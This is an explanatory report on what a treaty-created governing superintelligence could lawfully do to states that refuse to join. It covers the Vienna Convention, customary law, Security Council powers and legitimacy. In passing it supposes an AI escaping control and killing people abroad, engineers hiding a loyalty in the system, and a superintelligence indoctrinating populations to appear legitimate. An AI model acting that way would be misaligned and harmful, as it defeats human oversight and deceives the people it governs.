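# States that refuse to join a treaty creating a governing superintelligence

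## What the treaty would create, and which states might stay out

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and military planning to the design of more AI. Nobody has built it yet. People usually worry that whoever does will lose control of it or use it to control everyone else. Some writers imagine that states could avoid both dangers by signing a treaty that creates a single superintelligent system, settles in advance what it may do, and gives it powers to govern the world. Some states would probably refuse to join. What could the system rightfully do to a state that had never accepted it, and what follows if the answer is "nothing"?

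In this report, "the charter" means the treaty and "the steward" means the AI it would create. The charter would state the steward's powers and their limits. No such charter exists and no government is negotiating one, so every claim about what a steward could or should do is conditional.

A charter could give the steward either of two jobs, or both. The first is to prevent dangerous AI by tracking the specialised chips that AI needs, monitoring what people train on them, and stopping anyone from building a rival superintelligence. The second is to govern wider affairs, such as by forbidding wars, sharing out a river's water, or protecting people's rights against their own governments. The case for imposing each job on an unwilling state is different, even though an AI able to police every data centre could presumably police a border as well. A superintelligence that escapes control in one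 country could kill people in all the others, which gives the others some claim to a say in whether anyone builds it. It is much harder to justify giving them a say in how that country runs its courts. A state could therefore reasonably accept a steward that prevents dangerous AI but reject one that governs wider affairs.

The nearest real proposals stop well short of creating a governing superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants superintelligence banned. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI researchers, sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The halt would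 work mainly by controlling compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. The draft would ban any training run that takes more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already in use in 2025, took about four times as many operations to train. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, together worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

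William MacAskill, a philosopher, instead proposes that a coalition build superintelligence. Under his draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), nine founding members, led by the United States, would pool money and chips to develop AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, and then superintelligence. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites. Members would vote in proportion to their investment. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but the most serious, such as what the AI should aim at and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. This treaty comes closest to a charter for a governing superintelligence because it would create a superintelligence, but governments would still do the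 governing. The leaders of all the founding members would hold kill switches for the data centres.

The third proposal is a story, "AI 2040: Plan A" (July 2026), by the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers the story as a recommendation, not a forecast.

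None of the three would establish a governing AI. They are still useful here because each addresses states that stay out, and a steward would face the same states and ask much more of them.

### Parties, holdouts and violators

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for treaties, defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is called a third state. Signing a treaty is often not enough to make a state a party, because many treaties bind a state only after it has ratified them and enough other states have done the same.

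In this report, a "holdout", which is not a term from the Convention, is a third state that could join the charter but declines. A state that the members refuse to admit is not a holdout, and it has a different and stronger complaint. The distinction can be a fine one. MacAskill's draft leaves China out of the founding group, on the presumption that the United States would not accept its inclusion, and leaves Taiwan out to make Chinese participation more likely. Both could join later as ordinary members. If they declined, they would be holdouts, though they could fairly object that the founders had offered them a lesser form of membership.

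Suppose two states each build an identical secret data centre, but only one of them has joined the charter. The member is a violator because it broke a promise, and it accepted the charter's penalties when it made that promise. The other state has broken no promise, so the steward needs some other justification for whatever it does to that state, even if the two data centres are equally dangerous.

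Withdrawal falls between these cases. A state that leaves under the charter's exit terms remains a party until its withdrawal takes effect, and stays answerable for what it did before then. After that it is a third state, and also a holdout if it can still rejoin. A state that joins, learns what members learn, and then leaves under those terms is a difficult case.

### Why a state might refuse

The plainest reason to stay out is sovereignty, a state's claim to run its own affairs without answering to a higher authority. How much this matters depends on what the steward does. Inspectors who count chips would be intrusive, but states have put up with similar inspections in arms control. An AI that decides whether a country may go to war, or how it must treat its prisoners, would take over much of what governments think a state is for.

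A government may also consider which states are behind the steward. In MIRI's draft, the United States and China are the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues want few states involved in changing its terms so that it can adapt quickly. In MacAskill's draft, the United States has 52 per cent of the votes, enough to pass any ordinary decision on its own. MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control. That may well be true, but it gives Indonesia or Nigeria little reason to sign. A steward could also make domination harder to undo than a lopsided voting rule does, because a majority can shift at the next vote, while an AI built around its founders' preferences might keep them permanently.

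A state might also stay out because it distrusts the AI itself. Scher and colleagues supply the argument for this distrust, although they use it to oppose building superintelligence at all. A modern AI's behaviour comes from automated training rather than code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can say with any certainty why the system made a given choice or how it would act in circumstances unlike its training. A government that believes this has good reason to reject a steward, and would help other states by saying so publicly. It might also distrust the people who built the steward, since a state that had no part in the training would struggle to tell whether somebody else's engineers had left a hidden loyalty in it.

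A less creditable reason to stay out is free-riding. A steward that keeps the world safe from dangerous AI also protects non-members, who avoid the burdens of membership. Those burdens could be large. Scher and colleagues expect their own treaty to mean forgone benefits from AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and a risk that secrets leak to inspectors. A state may stay out if it expects others to accept these burdens. Free-riding works only if the scheme survives without that state, so it tempts small countries most.

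A state essential to the scheme can also hold out for better terms. MacAskill describes how countries essential to the chip supply chain might do this to the United States. They could threaten to withhold their machines or to supply China, and they would bargain harder as a bloc than individually. Such a state may have no objection to the charter and only want more votes or money, but it benefits from appearing to object on principle.

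Most governments would have several of these motives at once, and outsiders would have trouble telling which one mattered most. The difference is important because a generous offer can bring in a state that is haggling, but it won't persuade a state that thinks the steward might be unsafe, and may make that state more suspicious.

### Three imagined holdouts

Three test cases help to keep the argument honest, because a principle that looks fine for one of them can look absurd for another.

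- **A chip-poor state.** It has no large data centres, no chip industry and no nuclear weapons. It would simply rather not live under a machine that other countries built.
- **A nuclear-armed middle power with its own data centres.** Its AI is some way behind the best, but it could train large models of its own, and it could make any attack on it ruinously expensive.
- **A leading AI power.** Its companies are at or near the front, and it might build a superintelligence before the charter's members have built a steward.

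Most treaties can live with a few absentees. If one country stays out of a fisheries agreement, the members catch less fish than they hoped and carry on. Preventing superintelligence is different because one success anywhere may be enough to defeat the whole effort. This is why Scher and colleagues hold that a halt must extend to all countries. Writing in late 2025, they reckoned that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause with no global enforcement would last longer, probably a couple of years, until the next developer drew level. (They add that nobody knows how far the frontier is from superintelligence, so drawing level is not yet catastrophe.)

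By that reckoning, a leading AI power could make the charter pointless by staying out. A middle power that stayed out would become a problem within years. A chip-poor state's refusal would hardly matter, because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and a country that cannot get them can refuse to join without endangering anyone.

That might not last. The chip-poor state might invite in a foreign company that wanted to keep its chips away from the steward. It might also steal a finished model, a risk that MacAskill takes seriously in non-participating countries generally, though it would still need hardware to run it. The larger doubt is whether superhuman AI will continue to require so much compute. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers will probably find and publish a learning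 method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that roughly 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on scale. Both are guesses, but if the first reader is right, any state with a university could potentially build such an AI, and the steward would have to watch all of them. Scher and colleagues partly share the first reader's view. They expect models trained at their fixed limit to become more capable as methods improve, which is one reason their draft restricts research as well as chips.

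The importance of each holdout changes if the steward's job is to govern wider affairs. A steward that settled fishing quotas or trade disputes could work reasonably well for its members alone, whichever states stayed out. If it had to enforce a ban on war, the absence of the nuclear-armed middle power would be at least as serious a gap as that of the leading AI power. If the chip-poor state persecuted a minority, it would be the most pressing holdout of the three for a steward with a duty to protect human rights, even though it threatens no other country and has no bearing on AI safety.

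### How states divided over AI in 2026

No government has had to take a position on a charter. In 2026, governments did not all take the same position on much milder AI agreements.

On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed the year before. Twelve of the founders are Asian and ten are African, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, and the others include Brazil, Russia, Cuba and Serbia. (They are signatories. Whether each is yet a party depends on the agreement's terms for entering into force.)

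On 21 September a different group, led by Finland and Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a non-binding political statement. Its signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models, the most advanced ones, before release. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders had signed at the launch, from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China and the other nuclear-armed states had not signed.

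The list has since grown. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By 2 November, about 30 countries, including Norway, Canada, South Africa and several EU members, had signed what appears to be the same call, according to *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) on the Slovak news site Teraz.sk.

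An American signature looked unlikely throughout. In the week of the launch, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group. On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump gave a reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, republished as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). At the start of October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). His position had changed little by 19 November, when he met Xi again in Shenzhen and warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

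Only a leading AI power can have Trump's reason. Any state can cite sovereignty or distrust, but a state that believes it is winning also has a lead to lose, and it may think it would give up more than the others under any shared arrangement, however fair. American companies do not all share this view. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) on 9 November, alongside the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it.

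These lists are not a reliable forecast of who would join a charter. The September call includes the sentence "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, also called for the technology to remain under human control. A steward that governs would be hard to reconcile with these positions unless the charter left final decisions to people. Finland and Norway, which did more than anyone to get other governments to sign something in 2026, might therefore well stay out themselves.

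## The rule that treaties bind only the states that join them

If Finland and Norway stayed out, the charter would create no legal duties for them, however many other states had joined. International lawyers call this the pacta tertiis rule, after a Latin maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit outsiders. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets it out in five articles, and hardly anyone disputes it. The United States, France and India have never joined the Convention, so it does not bind them, but the rule is also customary law and they rely on it too. A steward would therefore need some legal basis other than the charter for any power over a holdout. Lawyers have suggested several such legal bases for other treaties, and most depend on something the outsider agreed to earlier or failed to object to.

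### What Articles 34 to 38 provide

Article 34 sets out the general rule that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. The next articles define what counts as consent, and they set a much stricter standard for duties than for rights.

Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has not joined a treaty acquires a duty under it only if the parties intend the treaty to create that duty and the state expressly accepts it in writing. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted these rules, explained in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that the written acceptance is in effect a second agreement alongside the treaty, and that this second agreement is what binds the outside state. A state that refused to join the superintelligence treaty could therefore accept one of its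 duties, such as letting inspectors count its chips, and reject the rest.

Rights are easier to acquire than duties. Under Article 36, the parties must intend to give the third state a right, but the state is then presumed to assent unless it indicates otherwise. A state that uses the right must keep to the conditions attached. If the charter offered every country the steward's medical research, provided that nobody used it to make weapons, a holdout that took the research would have to respect that condition. But a "condition" that recipients obey the steward in everything would really be a duty, and would probably need written acceptance under Article 35.

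Under Article 37, a third state that has accepted a duty can drop it only if the parties agree, and the parties can change it only if the third state agrees, unless they all agreed otherwise. The parties can withdraw a right they gave a third state unless they intended it to be irrevocable without that state's consent. A holdout that accepted inspections in writing would therefore be unable to end them on its own, but the members could stop sharing the medical research if they had never promised to continue.

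Article 38 leaves one door open. A rule that first appears in a treaty may later bind outsiders as customary law.

Members could not bind a holdout by threatening to attack it unless it signed. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The article does not mention economic pressure. Many developing countries at the Vienna conference wanted it to, but they secured only a non-binding declaration.

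### Why the rule exists

The maxim comes from Roman contract law, but the Commission based the modern rule on the sovereignty and independence of states. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, makes the same point through equality, arguing that if some states could make rules for others by treaty, the others would not be their legal equals. Without the rule, for example, two countries could sign away a third country's coastline.

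Courts applied this rule well before the Vienna Convention. In the Island of Palmas case, the United States and the Netherlands both claimed a small island south of the Philippines. The United States based its claim on Spain's cession of the Philippines in 1898, and other countries had recognised Spanish sovereignty there in treaties. Max Huber, the arbitrator, held in 1928 that those treaties could not bind the Netherlands, which had not signed them, and he awarded the island to the Netherlands.

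The Free Zones case of 1932 is closer to the problem of a charter, because most of the great powers backed the treaty involved. France had long been obliged to keep certain districts near Geneva free of customs duties, for Switzerland's benefit. An article of the Treaty of Versailles described these arrangements as out of date, and France argued that the article had abolished them. Switzerland was not a party to the treaty, but in a 1919 note to France it had accepted the article on certain conditions, including that the zones survive. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that the article bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it in the note.

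By 1966 the members of the Commission all agreed that a treaty can never impose a duty on an outside state without its acceptance, but they disagreed about whether a treaty can give such a state a right without its acceptance.

### What members may do without a holdout's consent

The rule protects the legal position of states outside a treaty, but not their wider interests, which treaties often damage. The Soviet Union had good reason to dislike the North Atlantic Treaty, and in 1951 it tried to talk Turkey out of joining, but Schweisfurth observes that it could oppose the treaty only by political means.

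Schweisfurth's two smaller examples are more useful for a charter. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, members had to limit their coffee imports from non-members whenever export quotas were in effect. A non-member could lose a lot of sales, but it had no duty under the agreement, because the members were restricting only themselves. Charter members could similarly agree not to sell chips to a holdout, unless another treaty required them to keep trading. The other example is the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, whose supervisory board could *request* estimates from governments outside the convention and *propose* consultations with them. A steward could likewise ask a holdout for information, and the holdout could decline.

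A holdout has no duty to join the treaty. Some Soviet lawyers argued that every state has a right to take part in treaties of general importance, partly because states must co-operate. Schweisfurth replied that a duty to co-operate would also apply to the outsiders and would oblige them to join, which no government accepts. A state that the founders shut out therefore has no general right to be let in.

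### Custom, and the states that object to it

The most promising way to bind a holdout is through customary law. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties recognizes that a treaty's rules can bind non-members if they become custom. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule requires a general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. A treaty can start this process. The Hague Conventions on land warfare began as ordinary treaties, and after the Second World War the Nuremberg tribunal held that their rules had come to bind all states.

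There is an old dispute about how far a state must agree to a customary rule before the rule binds it. In the North Sea Continental Shelf case of 1969, the International Court of Justice took the view that general acceptance can be enough, provided that it includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects. Schweisfurth prefers the stricter view that a rule binds only states that have themselves recognised it, and worries that under the looser test a group of states could write a treaty and call it custom to avoid Article 34.

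In 2018 the International Law Commission took a position closer to the Court's, with an exception for a "persistent objector". A state that objects while a rule is still forming is exempt for as long as it keeps objecting, but it must do so clearly and let other states know. An objection after the rule has formed comes too late, so a new country cannot use the exception to escape rules that formed before it existed. One speaker in the record of the Commission's *855th Meeting* (1966) accepted that a newly independent state must follow existing custom although it had no part in making it.

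A leading AI power would be specially affected by any customary rule about superintelligence, so such a rule could hardly form without it. If one did form, the leading power could exempt itself by objecting from the start. Less determined holdouts are more likely to be bound, because refusing to join a treaty is different from objecting to every rule in it. For example, a government might reject the steward but tell the UN each year that nobody should build an uncontrollable AI. If enough other states agreed and acted on that view, the government could be bound by a customary ban that it had helped to create.

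A state that refused to join would still owe the steward nothing. A general practice can produce a rule such as "do not build this", but it is much harder to see how it could produce a duty to obey one particular institution when only the states that joined are in the habit of obeying it.

A treaty's importance does not make it binding on states that haven't joined, though supporters of a charter might argue that this treaty is too important to leave to consent. Some Soviet lawyers used that argument for the Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons. They held that such treaties bind everyone because peace depends on them and because a few outsiders could defeat their purpose. Schweisfurth accepts both points but rejects the conclusion. They are excellent reasons for wanting every state to join, but they do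 not show that a state that hasn't joined is bound. If they did, the states that drafted a treaty could bind all the others by being right about the danger, or just by believing they were right.

A few rules bind even states that object to them. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention describes a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022), a state cannot escape such a norm by persistently objecting to it, and acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states is enough to establish one. The Commission's non-exhaustive list includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. Governments do not entirely agree on what role objections play. In a United Nations debate, Britain's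 delegate argued that objections made while a rule is forming help to show whether it has become peremptory, while Cyprus said the persistent-objector rule should have no bearing on peremptory norms.

A ban on superintelligence is far from being recognized as a peremptory norm. For now, peremptory norms limit the charter more than they help it, because a treaty that conflicts with one is void. A clause letting the steward commit aggression against states that refuse to join would void the entire charter.

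### The Marshall Islands against India and Pakistan

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, a very small country where the United States had repeatedly tested nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to hold nuclear-armed states outside the NPT to a duty like one in the treaty. It filed claims at the International Court of Justice against all nine states that it said had nuclear weapons. Only the claims against India, Pakistan and Britain went further, because those three had already accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six to accept the Court's jurisdiction for these cases, and none did.

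Britain is a party to the NPT, but India and Pakistan have refused to join. Article VI of the treaty requires each party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The Marshall Islands argued that this duty had also become customary law and that India was breaking it by expanding its arsenal.

The Court had given this argument some encouragement in a 1996 advisory opinion, when it declared unanimously that there is an obligation to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. But a lawyer for either side could use another passage, in which the Court wrote that the obligation formally concerns the parties to the NPT, which it called the vast majority of the international community, and that realistic disarmament needs every state to co-operate.

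In *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the International Court of Justice did not choose between the readings. It dismissed the claim against India by nine votes to seven because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed it. The Marshall Islands had cited two speeches at international conferences as evidence of a dispute. The majority found that the first was an appeal for greater effort and that the second was too general for India to know it was being accused of a breach. The Court dismissed the cases against Pakistan and Britain on the same ground and the same day, as the American Society of International Law noted.

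The court expressly left open whether the customary duty exists, how far it extends and whether India had complied. The judgment is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that important treaties come to bind holdouts. The Marshall Islands also asked for far less than a steward would need. It wanted India to negotiate, while a steward would want a holdout to stop building something or to let inspectors in.

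According to *Nuclear Weapons and the Court*, one judge, Vice-President Yusuf, saw no dispute with India and Pakistan because both had consistently supported disarmament. Praising a treaty's goal can thus make a holdout harder to sue, but it also makes it harder for the holdout to claim later, as a persistent objector, that it had rejected the goal all along.

A holdout would still owe other states some duties. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had killed more than 40 British sailors, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. Charter members could reasonably argue that a reckless superintelligence project breaches this duty. If they won, they would be entitled to have the holdout stop and make amends, but the steward would not gain a right to run the holdout's data centres.

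### Islands, canals and Antarctica

Some lawyers hold that a treaty settling the status of a place, such as a canal, can bind every state. They call such an arrangement an objective regime. A charter for AI doesn't fit this category easily, because people can train AI in any country with enough chips and electricity. Its supporters might still argue that superintelligence concerns everybody at least as much as a canal does.

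The leading example is the Åland Islands, in the Baltic between Sweden and Finland. In a treaty of 1856, Russia promised Britain and France not to fortify them. Finland took over the islands after becoming independent in 1917, and Sweden wanted the promise kept. Jurists advising the League of Nations concluded in 1920 that Finland had to keep it and that Sweden could insist that it did. The treaty therefore appeared to bind Finland and give Sweden a right, though neither had been a party to it.

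The jurist Philippe Cahier, on whom Schweisfurth relies, argued instead that Finland took over the islands from Russia together with the obligation attached to them. Cahier found only one other case in practice, Namibia, and thought the idea of an objective regime was unnecessary there. He considered two doubtful precedents too few to establish a rule.

Canals are even weaker examples. The treaties on Suez, Panama and Kiel open those waterways to foreign ships, so outsiders get a right, which Article 36 already covers. The main burden falls on the country that has to let the ships through. Schweisfurth points out that nobody could set up a legal regime for the Panama Canal without Panama. By the same reasoning, charter members could make rules for a data centre in a member's territory and require foreign customers to follow them, but they could not create a regime for data centres in a holdout's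 territory.

Members of the International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention, disagreed about how the Antarctic Treaty affects states that haven't joined it. Twelve states signed the treaty in 1959, keeping the continent for peaceful purposes and freezing disputes over who owns it. Some members cited it as a modern objective regime, meaning one that binds even outsiders. Others thought such a treaty affects outsiders only if they accept the rights it offers or if its rules become customary law. The Commission left objective regimes out of its draft because it doubted that states would generally accept a rule recognising them.

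The parties to the Antarctic Treaty have been careful not to claim that everyone must obey it. They promised only to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to see that nobody acts against the treaty's principles in Antarctica. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the UN against what it regarded as a self-appointed club running a continent that belonged to everyone. The parties brought more developing countries into their decision-making, and Malaysia joined in 2011.

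If Malaysia had said nothing for 30 years, its legal position might have been worse. Eckart Klein found in a 1980 study, which Schweisfurth discusses, that no treaty of this kind binds everyone by its own force, but that outsiders can become bound by recognising the arrangement or acquiescing in it. A holdout that did not want to be governed by the steward would be wise to protest early and keep protesting.

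### Recognising a body and obeying it

In September 1948 an armed Zionist group assassinated Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator, in Jerusalem. Israel was not yet a UN member. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a government responsible for such an injury, even if that state had never joined. In its 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion, the Court said yes. It reasoned that the UN's 50 founders, who represented the vast majority of the international community, could create a body with "objective international personality", meaning a legal existence that non-members also had to recognize.

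The Court's ruling is the closest international law comes to letting a group of states create something that all other states must accept. Schweisfurth thinks the Court was wrong. It gave hardly any reason beyond the number of founders, and it seems odd that every state should have to recognise an organisation other states have invented when no state has to recognise another state. In the 1980s many socialist countries still refused to recognise the European Economic Community.

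If the Court was right, its reasoning would apply only to a charter with very wide support. MacAskill's nine founders are far fewer than a vast majority of today's states.

Even for a charter with 150 members, the opinion would support at most a power to bring claims against holdouts, which is different from a power to give them orders. A company can sue a stranger who damages its property, even if the stranger never bought its shares, but it cannot tell the stranger when to come to work. The UN's claim over Bernadotte concerned an injury to its own agent. If a holdout's forces killed the steward's engineers or wrecked its data centres, the organisation running the steward could perhaps demand compensation on the same basis. But the opinion does not support a claim that the holdout must follow the steward's decisions about AI, still less its decisions about courts or rivers.

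### The United States and the deep seabed

The United States is currently testing several of these arguments over mining on the Pacific seabed. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of mankind, and companies may mine it only under contract with the International Seabed Authority. The convention has around 170 parties, but the United States has never joined. Its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 treats mining there as a freedom of the high seas, open to anyone who shows reasonable regard for other users, and allows the American government to license it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials by executive order to speed up the licences.

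American officials have since moved some way towards issuing the licences and permits. In June 2026 Deep Sea Minerals Corp. announced that its application to explore the Pacific seabed had passed an early check for "substantial compliance", according to Schuler (2026) in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*. By the end of September the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the applications, had certified an exploration application from The Metals Company USA, the first it had certified under the Act since Trump took office. On 9 November the parent company said it expected a decision by mid-December on an exploration licence and a permit for commercial mining in international waters, as Marine Technology News reported in *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The exploration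 leases that American officials awarded later that month are separate and cover federal waters, according to Tomassoni (2026) in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*.

Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September. They allege that NOAA broke the Act's rules on transparency and public participation by keeping the relevant documents from the public, as one of them, the Center for Biological Diversity, explains in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The suit concerns whether officials followed American procedure, so a win for the groups would not settle whether the United States may license mining there at all.

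The Seabed Authority holds that no state may exploit the international seabed outside the convention, whether or not it has joined. Treaty law cannot bind states that have not joined, so the Authority must rely on customary international law, and the United States has a mixed record of objecting to the claimed custom. It voted in 1970 for a General Assembly declaration that the deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind. It rejected the 1982 convention because of the mining terms, then signed a 1994 agreement revising them, but the Senate never approved it. An opponent can fairly call this objection inconsistent, though the United States can fairly answer that it has never agreed to let the Authority decide who mines.

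Both sides probably have a point. The rule that no country can own the deep seabed may well bind every state by now, and the American act itself disclaims any sovereignty there. The Authority's monopoly on licences is much more specific, and a state that has refused it since 1982 has a strong case for being exempt. A steward would face the same difficulty. It might persuade the world that nobody may build a dangerous superintelligence and still fail to establish a rule that everyone needs its permission to train an AI.

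Members of the convention have lawful ways to respond. The Metals Company is Canadian, and Canada is a member, so Canada has duties concerning what its companies do on the seabed. Other members can refuse to buy the minerals.

### What UN members have already agreed to

Almost every holdout would already have consented to take orders from the UN Security Council. The UN has 193 members, and under Article 25 of its Charter they agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, their Charter duties prevail over their duties under any other treaty, and Article 30 of the Vienna Convention preserves that priority.

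Article 2(6) of the UN Charter directs the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with its principles, so far as peace and security require. Schweisfurth reads this as placing a duty only on the UN, not on non-members, which fits the pacta tertiis rule. The point now matters for very few places, but one is Taiwan, which has no UN seat of its own and makes most of the world's advanced chips.

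The Council could use these powers against dangerous AI only after determining that a project threatened international peace. It could then order every member to halt training above some limit or to admit inspectors. It has made general rules before. In 2004, resolution 1540 required all states to ban anyone from helping terrorists and other private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This covered India, Pakistan and Israel, although none of them had joined the NPT. The Council could presumably name the steward's organisation as its inspector. A holdout's UN membership would then oblige it to admit the inspectors, and under Article 103 a conflicting treaty would not excuse it.

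On these terms, the steward would work for the Council, which could end the arrangement. Permanently transferring the Council's power to decide what threatens peace would go well beyond asking the steward to carry out a decision, and its legality would be doubtful. The arrangement would also be limited by subject matter, because an uncontrolled superintelligence is plausibly a threat to international peace but a country's unfair courts usually are not. The Council has, however, sometimes treated mass atrocities within a single country as such a threat.

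A decision of this kind needs nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) can veto it. A permanent member can veto enforcement measures aimed at itself, because the duty to abstain in one's own dispute applies only to votes on peaceful settlement.

A more ambitious plan would write the steward into the UN Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment binds all members once two-thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have adopted and ratified it. India could vote against such an amendment and still be bound by it, because India accepted that procedure when it joined the UN. This is the only route by which a large majority could lawfully give a steward standing powers over an unwilling minority. It requires the United States, China and Russia to agree, and a dissenting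 state might leave the UN, as the founders recognised in 1945 that a member might do over an amendment it could not accept.

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. The Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, so the parties to a treaty creating a governing superintelligence could not use that treaty to license the superintelligence to attack a state that refuses to join.

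### The law for each of the three holdouts

The chip-poor state would be the easiest to bind, though binding it would be least necessary. Charter members could refuse to sell it chips, forbid their companies to build data centres there, and share the steward's research with it only if it met certain conditions. The charter alone could not make it accept an inspector or change how it treats its citizens. If it persecuted a minority, it might be violating human rights treaties it had joined, or the peremptory ban on genocide, but neither would give the steward jurisdiction over it. The Security Council could impose duties on it concerning AI. Because it has no veto, it would need a permanent member to block them on its behalf.

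The legal position of the nuclear-armed middle power depends largely on whether it has a veto in the UN Security Council. India, Pakistan and Israel have none, so they would be in the same legal position as the chip-poor state despite their nuclear weapons. France and Britain could veto any Council measure against themselves and any amendment to the UN Charter. In either case, treaty members could lawfully cut off the middle power's supply of chips, and it could stay outside a new ban under customary law by objecting before the ban took hold.

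If the holdout were a leading AI power such as the United States or China, it could veto UN Security Council action and object to any new rule of customary international law, which might never form without its support. Treaty members could still withhold their chips, machinery and markets. They could also argue that the holdout's project endangered them in breach of duties every state already owes. But neither country accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so the Court could not rule on that argument without some further consent from the holdout, which could continue its training run in the meantime.

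## Whether authority without consent can be legitimate

Suppose the Security Council ordered a middle power to admit the steward's inspectors, and it complied because it feared sanctions. The order would be lawful and effective, but people in that country could still ask what right the steward, or the states behind it, had to tell them what to do. Philosophers have mostly asked this about governments and their own citizens. Their answers apply fairly well to a steward, and most imply that other countries may stop a holdout from endangering them, but that this doesn't give anyone the right to govern it.

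### Legal, effective, justified or legitimate

An act is legal if the rules in force allow it, and a power is effective if people do what it demands, but neither legality nor effectiveness shows that anyone had the right to make the demand. For example, a conquering army can be effective, and the Security Council can lawfully adopt a decision its members voted for out of pure self-interest.

Legitimacy is the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish this from the sociological sense, in which an institution is legitimate if people widely believe it has that right. People can be wrong about that. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, points out that if belief were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. A superintelligence might be extremely good at indoctrination, so its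 popularity would be poor evidence of its right to govern.

A legitimate institution gives people a reason to comply that does not depend on whether they like the particular rule. Buchanan and Keohane use the example of a club, whose members have a reason to follow even a rule they think is pointless, because they agreed to follow the club's rules.

A justification for coercing someone in a single case is much narrower than authority over them. If a man breaks down his neighbour's door to put out a fire, he does the right thing, and the neighbour would be wrong to stand in his way. But he gains no right to enter the house whenever he likes or to decide what happens in it. Similarly, the charter's members might be right to cut the power to a holdout's data centre if a dangerous AI were an hour from escaping, but the holdout would still owe the steward no obedience on anything else.

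### Consent, from persons and from states

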